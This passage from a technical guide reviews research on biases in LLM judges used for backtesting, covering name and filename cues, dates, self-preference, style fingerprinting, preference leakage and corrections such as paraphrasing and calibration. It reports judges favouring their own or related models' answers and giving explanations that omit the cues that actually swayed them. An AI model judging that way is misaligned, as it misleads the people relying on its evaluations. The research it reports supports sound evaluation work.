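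Showing model names doesn't always change the ranking. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored one another's reasoning about the risk posed by merchants, both with and without names. Hiding the names changed the scores but mostly preserved the models' order. This may be because some models were clearly better than others at the task.

A model's reputation is particularly misleading in a backtest because it comes partly from the historical results, so a judge that relies on model names will usually agree with those results. Agreement may fall when the team hides the names, and the lower figure is the better estimate of how well the judge assesses answers.

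The exception is a label that reflects the models' reputations. If the experts who labeled the answers knew which model wrote each one, a blind judge may disagree with them because it lacks information they should not have used. Chatbot Arena's anonymous votes have less of this problem.

A team can test how much names affect its judge by running each comparison twice, once with the correct names and once with the names swapped. If the judge picks the same name both times, and so a different answer, the name decided the verdict. This test is more informative than comparing agreement rates with and without names, because names can change many verdicts in opposite directions and leave the agreement rate unchanged.

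### Filenames, dates and unacknowledged cues

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested whether a filename alone can change a score. Popov took four texts he had written himself and never put online, and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing from 0 to 10. Each text appeared under six filenames: one neutral, two with a person's name and three with the name of an AI model. Each judge rated every text 152 times under each filename.

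The average effects were small. When the filename contained an AI model's name, GPT gave scores 0.09 points lower than with a neutral or human filename, Gemini gave scores 0.20 lower, and Claude gave scores 0.12 higher. No judge had a strong general preference for its own family's name.

The effects on single texts were larger. Claude rated a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename contained "Claude" than when it contained a rival's name, but it rated a book extract 0.56 points lower. Averaged over the four texts, the difference was only −0.10 points. An average effect near zero doesn't show that names are harmless, because agreement depends on individual verdicts.

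The way the text reaches the judge also matters. Popov's provider dropped the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename in the prompt. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, adding "Claude" to the filename raised the score Claude gave from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Claude opened an uploaded file. These figures come from one text and one judge, but they are a reason to test labels in the same setup as the backtest. Such tests are cheap, as the main experiment's 10,944 ratings cost about $36. Popov advises scrambling all metadata before the judge sees a document.

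Asking the judge to explain its verdict won't show whether a cue influenced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each text, they added a one-sentence label with an invented origin, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)". They then swapped the two labels and measured how much more often the judge chose a text when it carried the favoured label.

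Every judge favoured the supposedly newer story, by margins ranging from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Four of the six judges never mentioned the date in their explanations, and the other two mentioned it in at most 5% of cases. On the factual questions, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning a cue evidently doesn't stop a judge from using it.

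The judges also favoured stories attributed to a human over those attributed to an LLM, by 7 to 45 points, and almost never gave the attribution as a reason. Popov found the same preference in newer models when he repeated his experiment with 90 texts written by LLMs. All three judges scored files with an AI model's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a person's name. This preference matters for comparisons with human work, as in GDPval.

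Dates matter especially in a backtest because the newer model often won, so a judge that favors recent work can look accurate even if it judges quality poorly. The effect is probably smaller in a real backtest than in the study by Marioriyad and colleagues, which used older judges and dates of 1950 and 2025, a far larger gap than the one between two model releases. Nobody has measured the effect in a backtest, but deleting the dates has no downside.

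### Self-preference in blind medical rankings

Removing all these cues still leaves the text of the answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) measured how much self-preference remains when judges see only that text. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked about patient care. The same models then acted as judges, each ranking all eight answers to every question from best to worst. The answers were unnamed and in random order, and the researchers also told the judges not to try to identify the source.

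Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares how a model ranks its own answer with how the other judges rank that same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model's own judge.

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. If seven outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Writing good answers does not by itself raise a model's bias score, because the outside judges will rank those answers highly too.

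The average was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own answers. Ansari and colleagues then showed the judges the name of the model that wrote each answer to 200 of the questions. The table gives the blind result for all 620 questions, followed by the blind and named results for those 200.

| Judge | Blind, 620 questions | Blind, 200 questions | Named, 200 questions |
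|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +2.98 | +2.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | +2.26 | +2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +1.23 | +1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.98 | +0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.76 | +0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.78 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | +0.71 | +0.64 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| All judges | +1.22 | +1.24 | +1.15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about second on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth. Claude Opus 5's modest figure may understate its bias, because the other judges ranked its answers second on average, so it could move them up by little more than one place. The table therefore isn't a reliable ranking of how biased the judges are.

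Ansari and colleagues found a similar bias, +1.26, on 100 of the questions when they removed the scoring criteria from the prompt and asked only for a ranking. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, ranging from +0.53 to +0.62 depending on the length of the conversation.

Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a particular judge was wrong. Sol's answers, for example, might be better than the other judges recognised. But the judges can't all have been right about their own answers. If they had been, the ranks they gave themselves would average 4.5, the average of the ranks from 1 to 8. A bias of +1.22 means that those ranks averaged about 3.4, so the judges placed their own answers about 1.1 places too high on average, whatever the correct ranking is.

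### Why names can matter while hiding them changes little

Hiding the names, the obvious precaution, left self-preference slightly stronger. Revealing them reduced Answer Rank Bias by 0.094 places, or about 8%. This seems to contradict Chae and colleagues' finding that judges gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own.

One reason is that Ansari and colleagues used real names. The names that show a judge which answer is its own also show it which came from Claude Opus 5, and its opinion of that model may lead it to rate its own answer lower. Saraf and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in Gemini. Ansari and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and only Opus's own decline was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

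Answer Rank Bias also misses any effect of names that is the same for every judge. Suppose every judge moves Opus's answers up half a place on seeing the name. Opus's rank from its own judge and its average rank from the others improve equally, so the bias stays the same even though the ranking has changed. The fall of 0.094 is a good estimate of how names affect self-preference in this test, but it leaves out the effect of a shared reputation. That effect is just as harmful in a backtest, so the result doesn't justify leaving the names in.

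The preference that remains in blind tests probably comes from the text. Chae and colleagues' experiment without labels supports this, because its material contained no prose. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but some models made better selections, and some judges scored all models more generously. After controlling for both with a statistical model, Chae and colleagues estimated self-preference at +0.18 points on the 7-point scale.

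That estimate depended on two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which barely distinguished between selections and used one of two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. Such a judge can look biased when it isn't, because if other judges mark down its selections and it scores them like everything else, the difference appears as favouritism in the estimate. Without these two judges, the estimate was +0.003, and the only significant effect was that the remaining judges rated their own selections as slightly less original.

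Leaving out judges after seeing their scores can produce a convenient result, but a second analysis that kept all ten and let the size of the effect vary between them also found no significant average self-preference. The confidence interval was wide, from −0.08 to +0.44, and the judges differed considerably, so some of them may still favour their own selections.

The selections were not fully anonymous, since a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The models differed recognisably in the story elements they chose, but on average they didn't favour their own choices. This suggests that the preference in the medical study came from wording, formatting or ways of arguing. The two studies also differ in subject, scoring method and statistics, so the comparison is only indirect.

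Popov's second experiment is more direct because it measured both effects on the same texts. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each wrote 30 texts, and all three judged them under neutral filenames and under filenames that named a model family. The first column below shows how much higher a judge scored its own family's texts under a neutral filename than expected from its general strictness and the writer's quality. The second shows how much higher it scored those texts when the filename named its own family instead of a rival.

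| Judge | Own family's text, neutral filename | Own family's name on that text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

For GPT and Gemini, the text mattered much more than the name. Claude gave its own texts lower scores, although the slightly older Claude Sonnet 5 had favoured its own answers in the medical study. The direction of this bias can evidently change with the model version or the task, so a team has to measure it for its own judge.

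Blinding is worth doing in every backtest because it takes little work and removes the effects of reputation, dates and labels. But a judge related to the models being tested can still favor them. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers almost three places higher than the other judges did, even with the names hidden, so blinding doesn't justify keeping it as a judge in a backtest that includes its own answers.

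## Recognising models by style and rewriting outputs to prevent it

Blinding leaves the wording and layout of the answers unchanged, so a team can also rewrite them before the judge sees them. Rewriting helps only if the judge's preference depends on features that the rewriting removes, and it can also erase differences in quality that the judge should assess.

### What a trained classifier can detect

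*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) measured how well a model can still be identified from its answers after they have been edited. The researchers had one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 799 mostly open-ended prompts. They then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to identify which model wrote each answer, and tested it on prompts it had not seen in training. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

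The classifier could use four kinds of features. Layout features include length, headings, lists and punctuation. Stylometric features describe grammar and range of vocabulary. Lexical features are the words and short character strings themselves. Semantic features come from an embedding, a list of numbers that mainly represents a text's meaning.

| Version of the answers | Layout | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | All four |
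|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Format and punctuation removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then format and punctuation removed | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Even the harshest treatment left accuracy at more than four times the chance level. It removed formatting and punctuation, put the text in lower case and cut 15 words from each end of longer answers. No team could use it in a backtest, because a judge needs readable text. When Modarres and colleagues trimmed the ends and removed the formatting but kept punctuation and capitals, accuracy was 71.9%, the same as after paraphrasing. They didn't test this milder clean-up together with a paraphrase, but the result would probably lie between 55.9% and 71.9%.

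Paraphrasing hardly affected the layout features. The paraphraser, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to keep each answer's tone, approximate length and broad arrangement of paragraphs and lists. A team that wants to hide layout therefore has to remove it separately.

The task affected recognition accuracy as much as the editing did. With original answers to one set of prompts, accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice, 87.8% for creative writing and 84.7% for explanations. It fell to 39.4% when the models had to combine supplied notes and 35.9% when they had to rewrite a supplied passage, because these tasks leave less room for a model's own habits. Models should therefore be harder to recognise in a backtest on summaries or edits than in one on advice.

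Averages can hide a model that is still easy to identify. In the note-combining task, the classifier identified all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers but only 6 of GPT-4.1's 40. Part of that gap may come from a bias towards one label, since a classifier that labels doubtful texts "Claude" will correctly label most of Claude's answers. Shortening the answers doesn't fully hide the source either. The classifier still identified the model about 27% of the time from only the last 50 words of a paraphrased and stripped answer.

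A judge that compares two answers to the same question might notice more than these figures suggest. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of all eight answers to a prompt from each answer's embedding, removing what the answers had in common, accuracy on the original texts rose from 66.0% to 83.8%. But this method needs all eight answers, and the researchers didn't test whether judges make a similar comparison.

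### Fingerprints of related models

Models from the same family are harder, but rarely impossible, to tell apart. In tests with two candidates, where guessing gives 50%, the classifier's accuracy was between 61.4% and 72.1% on six pairs of Llama models. In other families, it ranged from 62.3% for two sizes of Qwen to 94.4% for two versions of Mistral Small.

Modarres and colleagues also tested three student models against the teachers they were distilled from. The table gives the accuracy with all four kinds of features.

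| Teacher and student | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, then format and punctuation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.3% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.7% | 88.2% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 76.9% | 71.9% | 62.8% |

A classifier can tell these students' text from their teachers', but that doesn't rule out preference leakage. A student's text may still be more like its teacher's than an unrelated model's would be, and a judge can favour a student that has picked up only some of its teacher's habits. A team therefore can't mark two models as unrelated in its lineage record just because a classifier separates them.

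Style should give a judge little help in telling apart close checkpoints of one model. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights, and then varied the strength of that addition in steps. Using one kind of feature at a time, the classifier told neighbouring steps apart only 51% to 53% of the time for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen. This is indirect evidence about checkpoints, because changing the strength of one addition is not the same as continuing to train.

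### What a judge notices

A classifier shows what information the text contains, but a judge may not use that information. Li and colleagues asked judges to recognise their own students. They either showed the judge one answer and asked whether its student wrote it, or showed it two answers and asked which was its student's.

| Judge | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
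| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

The classifier that scored 82.4% was BERT, a small language model from 2018. It had to choose among three students, which is harder than choosing between two, but it had trained on 80% of the students' answers. The judges had no examples, and a model has no obvious way to predict what a student trained on its output would write. Their poor results show that they couldn't name the source, but they may still have detected a difference.

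When shown two answers, LLaMA correctly picked its own student's in only 29.8% of pairs. That is too far from 50% to look like guessing, which suggests that it did detect a difference between them. It may have told the two styles apart but swapped the labels, as some judges did in the authorship tests on code, although Li and colleagues describe recognition as roughly random overall.

### Does recognition cause self-preference?

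*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was an early paper that argued LLM judges recognise their own outputs and favour them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and were then asked to distinguish their own summaries from those of the other models and of human writers. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both exceeded 90% accuracy. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, followed the same trend.

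Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove causation and that they hadn't controlled for the summaries' true quality. Both tests also showed the model two summaries and asked for "1" or "2", so a model that had learned through fine-tuning to pick its own summary might have kept picking it when asked which was better. That would raise both scores without explaining why an ordinary judge favours its own text.

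Later results are mixed. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) examined more than 6,600 comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Judges that claimed the wrong answer as their own were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63. But a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one might both prefer that answer and claim it as its own, so the mistake alone could produce a correlation.

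Chae and colleagues found that judges showed no significant self-preference on average for story selections after controls. If self-preference came from familiarity, with judges favouring whatever they find most predictable, they should have favoured their own distinctive choices. Chae and colleagues consider the result more consistent with recognition as the cause, since the patterns in those choices may have been too faint for a judge to recognise. But this is only weak evidence against familiarity, because the patterns may also have been too faint to make the selections more familiar to the judge.

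Li and colleagues' student models suggest otherwise, since judges favoured them without being able to identify them. In the medical rankings, Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured an answer from another model in their family about as much as their own. A judge that responded only to its own authorship would not be expected to favour the other model's answer. Recognition may strengthen self-preference, but favouritism evidently doesn't require a judge to know who wrote the text. A team that prevents recognition therefore still has to check whether the verdicts change.

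### Removing style, format or wording

Li and colleagues tested whether surface features contribute to preference leakage. They had Qwen3-8B rewrite the student models' answers in three ways, removing style, format or distinctive wording while keeping the meaning. They then recalculated the preference leakage score, which measures how far two judges diverge in favour of their own students, with Gemini 2.0 replacing Gemini 1.5 as a judge.

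| Pair | No rewriting | Style removed | Format removed | Wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT and LLaMA | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Removing style cut the leakage score by about half for the GPT and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the LLaMA and Gemini pair. Li and colleagues call the effect of wording minor. That fits the LLaMA and Gemini result, but changing the wording cut the score by more than a third for GPT and Gemini. They didn't remove all three features at once, so it isn't clear how much leakage would remain after a full rewrite.

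The features that help a classifier identify a model may not be the ones that sway a judge. In the fingerprint study, words and characters alone identified the source almost as well as all the features together, yet removing wording cues was the least effective change here. If a rewrite lowers a classifier's accuracy, a team can't assume that favouritism has fallen by a similar amount.

A lower leakage score also doesn't prove that the judges became more accurate. Suppose two judges give a student win rates of 60% and 40%, for a leakage score of 20%. If rewriting makes half of the pairs so similar that both judges pick at random, the win rates become 55% and 45%, and the score falls to 10%. Neither judge has become fairer on the remaining pairs, and some real differences in quality may have disappeared. The test supports the claim that surface features cause part of the gap between judges,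 but without human labels it can't show whether the new verdicts are better.

### Paraphrasing and calibration against human labels

A separate test by Li and colleagues did use human labels. They collected pairs from MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena votes and a third set of human preferences, with GPT-4 as the target model. Their measure, error bias, compares mistakes in the two directions:

error bias = (share of the target's losses that the judge calls wins) − (share of the target's wins that the judge calls losses).

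A judge that makes mistakes equally often in both directions has an error bias of zero. If a judge is right a fraction q of the time on average but leans towards the target by b, it errs on 1 − q + b of the target's losses and 1 − q − b of its wins, so its error bias is 2b.

| Method | Error bias, in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
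| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

By this calculation, the uncorrected judge leaned about 8.9 points towards the target. In a backtest in which the target won 8 of 10 comparisons, that lean would raise agreement by 8.9 × 0.6, or 5.3 points. The increase would be about 2.2 points with contextual calibration and 5.6 with paraphrasing.

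Contextual calibration adjusts the judge's verdicts and leaves the text alone. It estimates the judge's lean from similar comparisons in a held-out set (one kept apart from the test) and subtracts it. An invented example shows why context matters. On held-out pairs where humans split evenly, a judge gives model A an average probability of 62% for writing questions and 53% for coding. To correct a new verdict, the team can subtract the lean in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. If the judge gives A a probability of 60%, the corrected log-odds are

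writing: ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.41 − 0.49 = −0.08,

coding: ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.41 − 0.12 = 0.29.

The corrected probabilities are 48% for writing and 57% for coding, so A now wins only the coding comparison. A single correction based on the average lean of 57.5% would correct too little for writing and too much for coding, and A would still win both.

The calibration result is promising but preliminary, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They report no margin of error, so the rise from 17.8 to 18.7 after paraphrasing could be noise. They also describe the answer pairs in two ways. Under one description, a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, wrote one of the answers, and any model could have written the other. Under the second, GPT-4 itself wrote the other answer. If the second is correct, the test would mostly measure whether a GPT-4 judge prefers its own answers to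 its student's, which is self-preference and not leakage to the student.

Calibration needs earlier comparisons that involve the same model, and a newly trained model has none. The held-out comparisons used for calibration must also be excluded from the backtest, because including them would inflate the measured agreement.

The two tests don't contradict each other. In the rewriting test, the researchers removed one specific feature at a time from the answers of student models they had trained themselves, and measured the gap between two judges. In the human-labelled test, researchers paraphrased prompts or answers more generally, used older public comparisons and counted errors against human votes. Together the tests support removing style and format to check whether a verdict depends on them, but they don't support relying on paraphrasing as a correction.

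### Disguising who wrote the answer

Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise authorship with much smaller changes. Their judges answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each choice. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge had been wrong and the other model right, and had Llama 3.3 70B replace two words in the judge's reasoning with synonyms.

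The five main judges and four additional ones became less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The table gives the results for the additional four.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong: before | After | Self-recognition: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
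| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

These figures only loosely fit Mahbub and Feng's explanation that weaker recognition produced the gains. Mistral Small's accuracy rose the most, even though it rarely recognised its own answers before the swaps and its recognition fell by only about one point. After the swaps, three of the four judges still chose the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

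The swaps probably did not simply make the answers worse. In a control, the same changes affected judges much more when they assessed their own answers than when they assessed other models' answers. Thirty human annotators also showed no preference for either version in 2,500 comparisons between original and altered texts.

The swaps made some judges less accurate overall, because a method that makes a judge doubt its own answers will sometimes lead it to reject a correct one. When the cases in which the judge's own answer was right are included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

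Mahbub and Feng also tried a stronger disguise, in which each judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. They expected less favouritism, but self-recognition and the preference for wrong answers both increased. In their explanation, the judge relied on content once the style was the same and chose the answer it agreed with. Their human check covered the synonym swaps but not the paraphrases, so a loss of quality in the paraphrased rival answers may also have contributed.

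Another experiment set style against content by attaching the judge's reasoning to the rival's correct option and the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong one. This swap made the three stronger judges more likely to choose the correct option, so style could outweigh their original belief. The two weaker judges became less accurate.

Code allows a stricter test because a program can check whether a rewrite still works. Qwen3-Coder restyled solutions by two Llama models, and Mahbub and Feng discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output had changed. When the judge's own code was wrong, restyling raised accuracy in eight of the twelve pairings with other models and left it unchanged in four. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, for example, rose from 39.0% to 50.0% when it was paired with GPT-4o. The samples appear to be very small for some pairings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its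 size.

In these experiments, the researchers altered only one answer in each comparison, because they knew which one was the judge's. A backtest should treat both answers alike, which Mahbub and Feng didn't test.

### A rewriting procedure

The team should keep the original backtest and run a second one on the rewritten outputs. Comparing the two sets of verdicts shows how much they depend on the feature the rewrite removed, and the original results are still available if the rewrite fails.

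Formatting is the first thing to remove because it is easy to strip out and judges respond to it strongly. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in Markdown (simple markup for headings, bold text and lists) and one in plain prose. The share of verdicts for Markdown exceeded the share for plain prose by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

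A script can remove heading marks, bullets, bold text and decorative symbols from both answers and make the spacing uniform. It should keep punctuation, capitals and the order of the text. Tables, code and equations need separate treatment, since their layout carries meaning. The team reruns the judge on this version before changing any words.

Next, an outside model paraphrases both answers, one at a time, without being told their source. This paraphraser should have no known relation to the judge or to either compared model. A good starting point is the prompt that Modarres and colleagues used, which requires the paraphraser to keep every fact, number, example and expression of doubt, to add nothing, and to stay between 85% and 115% of the original length. The length limit matters because some judges prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones. When Soumik compared answers with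 padded versions of them, Llama 3.3 preferred the longer version by 44 points and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one by 12.

The team must then check that the paraphrases contain the same facts as the originals. Software can compare names and numbers and run any code, but a person should read a random sample for lost qualifications and altered claims. If the reader finds no errors in 300 rewritten answers, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Each comparison has two answers, so if 2% of answers contain errors, about 4% of comparisons will contain at least one.

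The historical labels record what people preferred in the original text, and rewriting may change those preferences. To check, new raters can judge a sample of the original pairs and a sample of the rewritten ones. If they agree with the historical label on 80% of the originals but only 72% of the rewrites, the rewriting has removed or altered something people cared about, and the judge's agreement on the two versions is no longer comparable. Detecting a drop of that size with 80% probability takes about 440 pairs of each kind.

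Last, the team retrains the source classifier on the rewritten answers. Reusing the old classifier would exaggerate how well the rewrite hides the source, since it may rely on stylistic traits that the paraphraser has replaced and miss new ones. All answers to one prompt should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the classifier can't use the topic to identify the model. With two models, where chance accuracy is 50%, a fall from 90% to 65% means that the rewrite has hidden much of the identifying style but not all of it.

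An outside judge can serve as a control for the verdicts, much as judges of other models' answers did in the synonym test. Suppose the related judge picks model A in 62% of the original comparisons and 55% of the rewritten ones, a drop of 7 points, while the outside judge goes from 52% to 50%, a drop of 2. The 2-point drop they share may reflect a real change in quality, which leaves 5 points as an estimate of how much the related judge relies on A's style.

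### What rewriting costs

Rewriting removes some quality along with style. A paraphraser tends to even out clear structure, well-chosen examples and precise verbs, all of which help readers. It may also repair a weak model's clumsy sentences and so narrow a gap that human voters had noticed. The judge's agreement with the human labels can then fall even though the judge is no worse, because the labels reflect differences that are no longer in the text. Only the human check on rewritten pairs can distinguish this loss from the removal of favouritism.

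The paraphraser also adds its own style. This does little harm if it affects both answers equally, but a paraphraser related to model A may leave A's text almost unchanged while reworking B's. Some models' rewriting is easier to recognise than others'. On the prompts that asked for a rewritten passage, Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts but only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's, which is chance level. A team can repeat a small part of the backtest with a second paraphraser. If the verdicts change, the choice of paraphraser is affecting the result.

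The judge should assess style in some comparisons, such as those of fiction, letters that must have a certain tone, and products whose users choose partly on presentation. Paraphrasing these answers changes what is being judged, so the team should give outside judges the originals and rely more on human raters. For factual, legal or technical answers, the team can usually remove the formatting safely and use the paraphrased version as a test. If the related judge's verdict stays the same after both changes, surface style probably didn't decide it. The judge may still prefer the answer because the judge shares the model's beliefs or mistakes, and a paraphrase that preserves the content can't remove that cause.

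## Measuring the favouritism that remains

A judge may still prefer a related model's answers after a team has hidden the names and rewritten the text. That preference is an error only if the answers don't deserve it. Researchers have tried several ways of separating favouritism from a correct preference. Two of their headline results seem to conflict, though much of the conflict disappears when both are put in percentage points. One study found favouritism in all four model families it tested, while another attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to uncertainty in the judge.

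### When a judge is right to prefer itself

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to determine when a judge was right to prefer its own answer. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU and MBPP+ (a set of programming tasks). Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

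Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. In the MATH500 comparisons with exactly one correct answer, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, it still voted for it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another in 100 pairs, exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and its own is correct in 95. It votes for itself in 92 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5. Then 92 of its 96 votes for itself are right, and it agrees with the answer key 93% of the time. Yet it wrongly votes for itself in four of the five comparisons it should have lost, and a backtest that reports only overall agreement would hide this.

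Even the 86% doesn't measure favouritism alone, because a judge that wrongly believes the answer to a problem is 12 will tend to prefer any solution that ends in 12, whoever wrote it. To show favouritism, a test has to compare how the judge treats its own mistakes with how it treats other models' mistakes.

### Replacing the judge's answer with an equally inferior one

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built that comparison. They start with a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference model's answer. They then find another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference. The judge compares the reference answer with its own answer and, separately, with the other model's answer:

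excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's inferior answer).

If the judge is bad at this question but does not favour its own answers, it should choose its own inferior answer as often as another model's, and the excess should be zero. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 35.5% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers 35.2%, an excess of 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own inferior answers 62.0% and the others 42.7%, an excess of 19.3 points.

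Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the experiments of four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues, and Mahbub and Feng. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty, and in their conclusion they report that the remaining 10.4% exceeds the control. The abstract could be misread as saying that 89.6% survives the control. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance under the control.

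The percentage is easy to misread because "measured self-preference" here means the probability that a judge votes for its own inferior answer, whatever the reason. A judge that chose at random would score 50% on that measure without favouring its own answers. Most of what the control removes is therefore ordinary error, not favouritism.

In percentage points, the remainder looks more substantial. A simple average over their published results, leaving out news summaries, gives a judge's own inferior answers about a 39% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers about 34%. The excess is almost 5 points, and it varies widely between judges. Among the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, it rises with every step in size:

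| Judge | Own inferior answer wins | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

A team that uses a large model as its judge can't take much comfort from the average.

The result was reversed for news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two of the judges Panickssery and colleagues had studied, gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' inferior summaries. This gap may reflect the quality of the replacement summaries more than the judges' preferences. A summary counts as inferior if it lost to the reference, but the margin is unknown. GPT-4's replacements came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which may have written better losing summaries.

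The same weakness could inflate the excess on other tasks if the judge's inferior answers were better than their replacements. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues first compared win rates against the reference models. A judge's win rate correlated closely with that of its replacements (0.85), so the two were about equally capable overall. They then repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. The second check is more convincing because it keeps the judge's mistaken belief the same in both comparisons.

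Replacements from the judge's own family can also hide favouritism towards that family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models equally, replacing its answer with another Qwen model's produces no excess, so the measurement misses the family effect. Roytburg and colleagues found that excluding such replacements made little difference to the overall results.

They also retested Chen and colleagues' finding that judges chose their own wrong answers less often after reasoning at length. With the control in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges tended to favour themselves more after reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore not a reliable remedy, and the bias still needs to be measured when judges use it.

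### Four families that judge one another

The replacement test measures a judge's favouritism towards its own answers and requires someone to know which answers are inferior. *Who Judges Matters* measured favouritism towards a whole model family without an answer key, by giving every pair of answers to every judge.

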